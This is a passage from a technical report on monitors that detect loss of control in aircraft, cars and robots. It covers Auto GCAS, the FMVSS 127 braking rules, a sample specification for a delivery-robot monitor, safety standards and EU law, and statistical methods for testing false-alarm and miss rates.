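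The developers ranked the system's rules in order of priority. It must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighter fleet, describes the second requirement by saying that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". Avoiding harm ranks above preventing collisions because an uncommanded pull-up at low altitude or close to another aircraft could itself cause a crash. The ranking also means that the system should stay passive if its position data are unreliable, even though it might then miss a real danger.

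The system uses GPS and a terrain map to predict where the aircraft is heading. To avoid impeding the pilot, it waits until any competent pilot would already have pulled up, then starts the recovery "at the last instant", in the words of the Air Force Research Laboratory.

Automatic action makes such a late threshold possible because it removes the pilot's reaction time. Suppose an F-16 dives at an angle of 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, losing 100 metres of height every second. A 5-g pull-up takes about 130 metres of height. If the aircraft needs another second to level its wings and build up to 5 g, the recovery has to start at about 230 metres. A warning to a pilot who takes 5 seconds to respond would have to come at about 730 metres. If pilots on a training attack normally pull up at 400 metres, they would hear the warning on every normal dive but would pull up before the automatic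 recovery started.

Before the system entered service, testers flew 141 hours with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, or one every five minutes, some of them over the Sierra Nevada, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The system first saved a pilot soon after the Air Force began installing it in September 2014, when it pulled the pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, the magazine reports.

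In a May 2020 post reproduced by Defence Blog, Lockheed Martin reported that the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) had saved 10 pilots and 9 aircraft, and that more than 600 US Air Force F-16s were equipped with it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count, 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The last two counts are undated, so they may differ only because one is older.

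The late threshold makes these saves more convincing, since a pilot who had not yet pulled up had almost no time left to do so. But the counts leave out unnecessary recoveries, so we can't tell from them how often the system interrupted a pilot who was about to recover. When it does interrupt, pilots can override it instead of switching it off.

### Automatic emergency braking and FMVSS 127

Automatic emergency braking also acts by itself, but on public roads with traffic close behind. The US standard, FMVSS 127, applies to new cars and light trucks. NHTSA adopted it in May 2024 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The system must be able to brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds from just over 10 to just under 145 km/h, and for a pedestrian at speeds up to 73 km/h. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch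 the vehicle or dummy in front of it. The car must also alert the driver if the system malfunctions.

The standard lets each manufacturer choose the threshold at which the brakes engage and how hard they brake. The brakes have to engage early enough to avoid contact in the tests, but late enough to pass two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers a trench in the road, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking.

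These two tests can catch a crude sensor error, but they don't establish a false-alarm rate per mile. Neither includes an overpass shadow, for example, which truck drivers have blamed for false braking in comments reported by Land Line's *NHTSA*. A car could also pass after braking at just under the 0.25 g limit for two seconds, which would slow it by about 11 miles per hour, within the range typical of the phantom-braking complaints about Teslas.

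The speed from which a car is required to stop largely determines how often its brakes will engage before a driver would have swerved. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage and then slow the car at 0.9 g. To stop behind a stationary car, the system has to trigger the brakes 1.1 seconds before impact at 50 km/h and 1.9 seconds before impact at 100 km/h. Moving 2 metres sideways at half a g takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed. If the driver intends to change lanes, the car might therefore brake unnecessarily during a window of 0.2 seconds at 50 km/h and a full second at 100 km/h. The car may recognise the manoeuvre from the driver's steering, but only once the manoeuvre has begun.

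Manufacturers object mainly to the ban on any contact. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their trade group, asked NHTSA to permit contact at low speeds and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five out of seven attempts. It cited tests in which the time to collision when the brakes engaged varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres in 0.15 seconds.

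The request for repeated attempts affects the threshold. A car that avoids contact in 90% of runs would pass a five-out-of-seven rule about 97% of the time. To have a 95% chance of completing 20 runs without any contact, it would need a 99.7% chance of avoiding contact in each run. A manufacturer could reach that rate by making the car brake earlier, but this also makes unnecessary braking more likely.

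NHTSA rejected both requests. It argued that one car had already met the requirements without being designed for them. The Alliance objected that even this car had not avoided contact in every run of the hardest test. NHTSA also cited rapid progress in an insurers' institute's tests at 70 km/h, where the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run rose from 10% to 56% between model years 2023 and 2024. That speed is well below the 100 km/h in the standard, so the improvement is weak evidence of whether cars can meet the most difficult requirement.

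NHTSA also refused to allow a button just for switching off automatic braking. This keeps annoyed drivers from permanently disabling the system, but leaves them no simple remedy if it brakes for no reason.

The Alliance sued in January 2025. It argues that requiring cars to avoid all contact at up to 62 miles per hour is unrealistic, Carrier Management (2025) reports. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

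On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to delay the compliance date for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in poor light. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

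NHTSA is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking. Those data would help in choosing a no-contact speed, because raising that speed prevents some crashes but probably adds some false alarms.

### What robots can borrow

Robot designers can use Kuchar's curves directly. The replays of a simulated robot arm by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues already contain the data needed to calculate, for each possible alarm time, how often the arm would have succeeded without intervention and how often the recovery script would have rescued it.

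A robot monitor can also use a late threshold like that of Auto GCAS. It can learn from successful runs how close the robot normally comes to trouble before recovering by itself, and raise an alarm only beyond that range. Conformal prediction already sets thresholds this way, using the peak scores of successful runs. An alarm this late mainly suits robots that respond to it automatically.

Aviation's definition of danger is harder to apply to robots. Aircraft alarms warn of clearly defined dangers, such as another aircraft coming too close or a mountain whose position is already mapped. Loss of control in a robot often has no such clear endpoint. Without one, engineers can't calculate the time remaining, as the collision-avoidance system TCAS does, or label an alarm as unnecessary.

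ACAS X also depends on a large record of how aircraft behave in close encounters. Airliners climb and turn within limits that change little, so a table calculated from old encounters remains useful. A new robot has no such record, and retraining its policy can change how it fails. Engineers could still set explicit penalties for false alarms and missed warnings, as ACAS X does, and recalculate the threshold after each update, but they would need new failure data each time.

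Finally, each aircraft system has an escape manoeuvre, such as a climb or a 5-g pull-up, that works in nearly every situation it was built for. Braking is similarly reliable for a car on a dry road with nobody close behind, and for a delivery robot on level ground. But the simulated arm's recovery script was likely to rescue only half of OpenVLA-OFT's failures on the altered tasks, so a better alarm would be of limited use there without a better recovery manoeuvre.

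## What must a monitor satisfy and prove before it is deployed?

The US braking standard lists the collisions a car must avoid on a test track. Most robots have no comparable list for loss of control, so the manufacturer or operator has to write one. They should finish it before testing starts, because once the results are in, it is tempting to choose limits the monitor has already met.

### A specification for one delivery robot

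The example below is for a fleet of 100 of the four-wheeled delivery robots from earlier sections, working ten hours a day. Each robot completes two deliveries an hour and loses control once in 1,000 deliveries, or about once in 500 hours. The numbers are illustrative, but most robots would need the same items.

| Item | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | more than 1 m off the planned path, or tilted more than 20 degrees | testers need a fixed event to count misses and false alarms |
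| Signals | motor commands, wheel speeds and rotation rate, 100 times a second | instability tends to appear in the commands, slipping in the wheel speeds |
| Longest delay | 0.1 s from measurement to alarm | the robot covers 20 cm in that time |
| Least lead time | 1.5 s | stopping takes 1.3 s, and the rest is a margin |
| False slowdowns | at most 1 per 10 hours | each loses about 5 seconds |
| False stops | at most 1 per 1,000 hours | each calls a supervisor and may leave the robot on a road crossing |
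| Misses | at most 10% of losses of control | each costs about 500 minutes of retrieval and repair |
| Intervention | lower threshold: slow to 1 m/s; upper threshold: stop and call a supervisor | an uncertain alarm justifies only a mild response |
| Monitor fails or loses data | slow down after 0.2 s without a valid result, stop after 1 s | a dead monitor is otherwise as silent as a healthy one |
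| Independence | own processor, power supply and gyroscope; the controller cannot switch it off | one fault should not disable both |
| Reset | the robot may end a slowdown itself, up to three times an hour; only a supervisor may end a stop | the fault may remain after the score has dropped |
| Logging | all signals from 30 s before to 10 s after each alarm, with scores, thresholds and software versions | reviewers have to reconstruct what happened |

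A monitor must be able to meet its limits on misses and false alarms at the same time. The monitor in the earlier example with bell-curve scores would raise about 86 false alarms per 1,000 hours if it were set to miss only 10% of losses of control. If it were limited to one false alarm per 1,000 hours, it would miss about 61%. The specification therefore has two thresholds. The lower one slows the robot down. If it is set to allow one false slowdown per ten hours, it would catch about 91% of losses of control, though slowing down won't prevent all of them.

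The lead time also limits how much data the monitor can collect before raising an alarm. If ordinary steering stays below 2.5 Hz, the Delft design rules give a moving average of at most 10 samples. The AC1 window should then cover at least 80 samples, or 0.8 seconds. A longer window improves sensitivity to slow instabilities, as van Beers and colleagues point out, but it also delays the alarm.

Lost data can be hard to recognise. A gyroscope that keeps repeating its last value looks like one on a steady robot, so the monitor has to check that each message carries a new time stamp or counter value. Stops caused by lost data should count as false stops. Otherwise, a monitor with a loose cable could stop the robot every hour and still meet its limit on false stops.

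*Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) compares monitors on the robot's main computer with monitors on a separate one. A separate monitor keeps working if the main computer crashes, but it has access to less internal data and its clock must be synchronised with the main computer's. If the two clocks differ by 0.05 seconds while the robot brakes at 2 m/s², the commanded and measured speeds will appear to differ by 0.1 m/s, and the monitor may wrongly report slipping. Ideally, the signals already travel over a shared data connection, so the monitor can read them without any change to the controller.

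### Performance levels and needless stops

The current edition of ISO 13849-1 (2023) grades the safety functions of machines from performance level (PL) a to e. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the level depends on how much redundancy the design has, how long each channel lasts before a dangerous failure, what share of such failures the system detects, and how well it resists faults that affect several channels at once. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) instead.

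| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 |

IEC 61508 counts a fault that stops the robot for no reason as a safe failure, and such faults can improve a design's rating. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the safety function from working when needed. The standard uses the "safe failure fraction", which is the share of failures that are either safe or detected. Suppose a design has 100 undetected dangerous failures and 300 other failures per billion hours, giving a fraction of 75%. Adding a part that fails 600 times per billion hours, always by stopping the robot, raises the fraction to 90%. One of the standard's assessment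 routes can then allow a higher SIL, although the robot has just as many dangerous failures and many more needless stops.

These failures are safe only for a machine that can stand still without power. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 stops the machine and then cuts the power, and category 2 stops the machine but leaves the power on. A category 0 stop would topple a standing humanoid. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, research on legged robots has focused on keeping them upright or reducing damage from falls, and has not addressed a certified protective stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) studies the related problem of how a monitor can learn when a humanoid can stop safely.

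### Standards for particular robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, defines a safety-rated monitored stop and a mode in which the robot keeps a safe distance from people. Part 1 excludes places open to the public (ISO, 2025), so the standard doesn't apply to a pavement robot.

Existing standards don't fully cover robots that have to balance. According to the proposal for a new standard hosted by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

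ISO 25785-1 should close this gap for industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. It excludes flying robots and robots outside industrial workplaces, so it would not cover the Delft drones or the delivery robot. Carole Franklin of the US Association for Advancing Automation said the target for publication is May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). The German standards body, DIN, lists a European version as planned. Until the text is final, manufacturers can't claim to comply with it.

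UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), requires the manufacturer to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer also chooses measurements that would show if the argument was wrong and tracks them in service. For the delivery robot, one such measurement could be the number of times it stops on road crossings.

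### European law from 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes close to requiring an early-warning system for autonomous mobile machines. A machine that needs remote supervision must alert the supervisor to present or impending dangerous situations that require intervention. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only with a view of the machine and its surroundings. The machine's own control system must perform the safety functions, so supervision can't replace automatic protection.

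The regulation also requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if a safety-related part has a fault or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The specification above applies the same idea to lost monitor data.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

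The European Commission must now write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's oversight duties into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, rather than apply those duties to machinery directly. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, warns in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on the requirements' exact content. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

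A monitor will count as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine belongs to a category that requires outside assessment. A safety component either serves to protect people or property or would endanger them if it failed. A monitor that stops a robot from tipping onto pedestrians would qualify, but one that only saves time on failed grasps probably wouldn't. Some manufacturers in the listed categories can avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The UK government expects few machines to meet both conditions at present, according to a memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

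Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning are one category that requires outside assessment. A monitor that adjusts its own threshold in service could plausibly fall into this category. It is less clear whether a network that stays fixed after delivery does.

| Standard or law | Treatment of needless stops |
|---|---|
| ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 | no limit; the required failure rates cover only dangerous failures |
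| IEC 61511, for process plants | the specification has to state the highest acceptable rate |
| ISO 10218:2025 | requirements for stopping safely, but no limit on needless stops |
| ISO 25785-1 | not settled, because the text is a draft |
| UL 4600 | part of the safety case where a stop creates a hazard |
| EU Machinery Regulation | alerts concern situations that need the supervisor; no limit on false ones |
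| EU AI Act | manufacturers declare accuracy, with no fixed limit on false alarms |

A company can therefore meet most of these requirements with a robot that stops far too often. The only limit on false alarms may be the one in the company's own specification.

### Why a learned monitor seldom carries the safety function

Hardware fails at random, and engineers can estimate how often from the failure rates of its components. A neural network has no parts that wear out. Its errors come from its training and recur whenever it gets the same input. The standards control these systematic errors through the development process, in which engineers trace every requirement to a piece of the design and a test. Much of a learned monitor's behavior comes from training data, so engineers can't trace a missed alarm to a particular line of code.

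The standard also requires much lower failure rates than a typical learned monitor achieves. If the delivery robot loses control once in 500 hours and the monitor misses 10% of these losses, it misses one every 5,000 hours. PL d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The comparison is loose because the standard's figures mainly describe hardware, but to meet that limit the monitor would have to miss fewer than one in 2,000 losses of control. Proving this at 95% confidence would take about 6,000 losses of control with no misses.

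Redundant hardware does not protect against perception errors that the modules share. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, built a prototype with two computing modules that work in parallel, as a step towards PL d. If one module breaks, the other can take over, but if both run the same network and it mistakes a person for a pillar, both will make the mistake. The paper describes AI perception as inherently probabilistic, while industrial standards require deterministic behaviour.

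Designers therefore often add the learned monitor on top of a simpler certified function, much as in the Simplex architecture. On the delivery robot, a certified laser scanner could stop the wheels whenever anything came within braking distance. The learned monitor could slow the robot earlier but could not delay or cancel the certified stop. If the monitor missed a hazard, people would still be as well protected from being driven into as they were without it. The scanner would not prevent the robot from tipping over, so the robot would also need a low centre of gravity or a certified speed limit on slopes. This arrangement allows the specification to accept a 10% miss rate.

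### How many hours prove a false-alarm rate?

If false stops occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is exp(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours, testers need this probability to be at most 5% when r is 0.001. That requires

T = −ln(0.05) / 0.001 ≈ 3,000 hours.

If false stops occur during the test, it has to be longer.

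| False stops during the test | Hours needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,510 |

Testers have to choose one row before the test starts, because if they start with 3,000 hours and extend the test after every false stop, a bad monitor gets several chances to pass.

The shortest test is also hard for good monitors to pass. A monitor that averages one false stop per 3,000 hours, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37% chance of completing the test's 3,000 hours without a false stop. It has a 65% chance of passing the 6,300-hour test, which allows two.

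The fleet of 100 robots collects 3,000 hours in three days. But three sunny days in June would include no icy conditions, and a thousand hours on the same smooth pavement provide less evidence than the formula assumes. The hours should cover the seasons, surfaces and loads that the robots will meet in service.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a monitor's false-alarm rate. The CineGo's two false alarms in 11 flights give a rate of 18%, but they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Showing that fewer than 10% of flights have a false alarm would take 29 flights with none, or 61 flights with only two false alarms.

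The same numbers apply to misses. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 10% of losses takes 29 losses of control, all detected in time. The CineGo monitor detected 34 out of 34, which would just meet this limit, though only for losses caused by a violent spin. The delivery fleet would have 29 losses in about two weeks of normal work. Retrieving and repairing the robots would take about 240 hours, at 500 minutes per loss, so it makes more sense to provoke most of the losses on a test track.

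### Replay, fault injection and silent running

Replay takes the fewest resources of any test. Engineers feed recorded measurements to the monitor and compare its alarms with what happened. Schirmer points out that an algorithm can move through a finished recording in any direction. A monitor on a working robot has only the measurements received so far, so replay has to deliver the data in the original order, with the original delays and gaps. Replay can't show whether an intervention would have worked, because the recorded robot did not respond to the alarm.

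For some monitors, a program translates a formal specification into code. Schirmer's thesis covers tools for this and their tests on drones at the German Aerospace Center. A proof that the translation is correct rules out many programming errors, but it doesn't show that a threshold of 0.88 in the specification is the right one.

In fault injection, testers cause faults on purpose. For the robot, they can delay motor commands, shift the load to one side or drive over a wet steel plate. For the monitor, they can unplug the gyroscope, freeze its readings, stop the processor or flood the data connection with other messages. The specification gives the expected result in each case. For example, the robot should begin to slow down within 0.2 seconds after the gyroscope is unplugged. These tests also provide evidence of the share of dangerous failures that the system detects, which ISO 13849 takes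 into account. But they cover only faults that somebody thought of, so the detection rate may be higher on the test track than in service.

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the monitor runs on working delivery robots and records when it would have raised an alarm, but sends no alarms to the robots or the supervisors. This is the best way to collect the 3,000 hours, because the conditions are real and nobody loses time to false stops. It also shows whether the monitor meets its 0.1-second limit while the robot's other programs are busy.

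During silent running, some robots will lose control even though the monitor would have warned of it. That is acceptable only if the robots already work without the monitor and other protection keeps people safe. Silent running can't show how supervisors respond to alarms, so the company should introduce the interventions in stages afterwards, perhaps starting with slowdowns on ten robots and adding stops later.

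### When an intervention hides whether the alarm was right

Once the robot acts on its alarms, reviewers can no longer see how those deliveries would have ended if it hadn't intervened. If they count an alarm as false whenever nothing goes wrong afterwards, all of a perfect monitor's alarms will count as false, because the robot avoided each failure. Counting every stop as a rescue is the opposite mistake, since it would make even a useless monitor look perfect.

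Retraining can build this error into the monitor. Suppose engineers retrain it on last year's deliveries and label each one by how it ended. Deliveries that the monitor rescued count as successes, so the new version learns to treat the warning signs before those rescues as harmless. It will then miss losses of control that the old version caught. Training data should leave out any delivery with an intervention or mark its outcome as unknown.

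A simulator can sometimes show what would have happened without the intervention by continuing from the recorded state, as in the replays by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues. The delivery robot's simulator would have to include the loose paving stone that caused the wobble, but the robot may not have recorded the stone.

Where a failure would do little harm, the company can also withhold the intervention at random. If it ignored one in ten slowdown alarms, it would have about 100 such cases after ten days. If two of them ended in a loss of control, the share of alarms that are real would probably lie between 0.2% and 7%. After 100 days and 18 losses in 1,000 cases, the range would narrow to about 1.1% to 2.8%. The upper threshold should stay active during this experiment, so the company still wouldn't see how some cases would have ended without intervention.

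Deliveries with scores just below the alarm threshold help estimate, without added risk, how often deliveries just above it would have ended in a loss of control without an intervention. If 1% of those just below the threshold end in a loss of control, about 1% of those just above it probably would have too. This comparison is of little use for scores far above the threshold, because all deliveries with similar scores triggered an alarm.

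For the false-stop limit, the safest rule is to count a stop as false unless the recording shows clear evidence of danger, such as a wheel off the ground, because the resulting rate will be too high rather than too low. Supervisors should judge each stop from the recorded signals before they learn how the delivery ended, since knowing the outcome can influence their judgement.

### After wear, repair and software updates

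New tyres, a replacement motor, a heavier cargo box or a retrained driving policy can all change a healthy robot's scores and make its threshold wrong. The specification should list these changes and the checks each requires.

Conformal prediction gives the minimum amount of new data needed to set a threshold. The limit of one false slowdown per ten hours is 5% of deliveries and requires at least 19 successful deliveries, which a repaired robot completes in a day. The limit of one false stop per 1,000 hours is 0.05% of deliveries and requires at least 1,999, which would take a single robot 100 days but takes the whole fleet one day. Engineers could therefore reset the lower threshold for each robot and share the upper one across the fleet, as long as no robot's scores differ greatly from the rest.

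Repeated recalibration can hide wear. If a robot's healthy AC1 rises from 0.50 to 0.53, then to 0.56 and 0.59, recalibrating after each rise makes the worn robot look normal again. The company should keep the first reference and send the robot for inspection once the total change from it exceeds a set limit, such as 0.05.

When engineers update only the monitor, they can replay old recordings and examine every alarm that appears or disappears. An update to the driving controller requires another period of silent running, preferably on a few robots before the whole fleet, because the old recordings no longer show how the robot behaves.

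Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone whose update counts as a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. A recalibration procedure written before the robot goes on sale is therefore easier to defend than an improvised one.

In service, the fleet may have one false stop a day, or seven a week. Chance alone would produce 14 or more in a week about once every year and a half, so a week with 14 is worth investigating. Reviewers should also sort the stops by robot, place and software version. If five of the seven come from one robot, it probably has a loose sensor, and raising the threshold for the whole fleet would be the wrong fix. One of Schirmer's methods can help by splitting a recording into segments and showing which part of the specification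 each segment violated.

Misses are easier to review than false alarms because there was no intervention to hide whether the robot would have lost control. After each miss, engineers can check whether the score rose too late, stayed just below the threshold or did not rise at all. A lower threshold could help in the first two cases, but the third requires a different signal.
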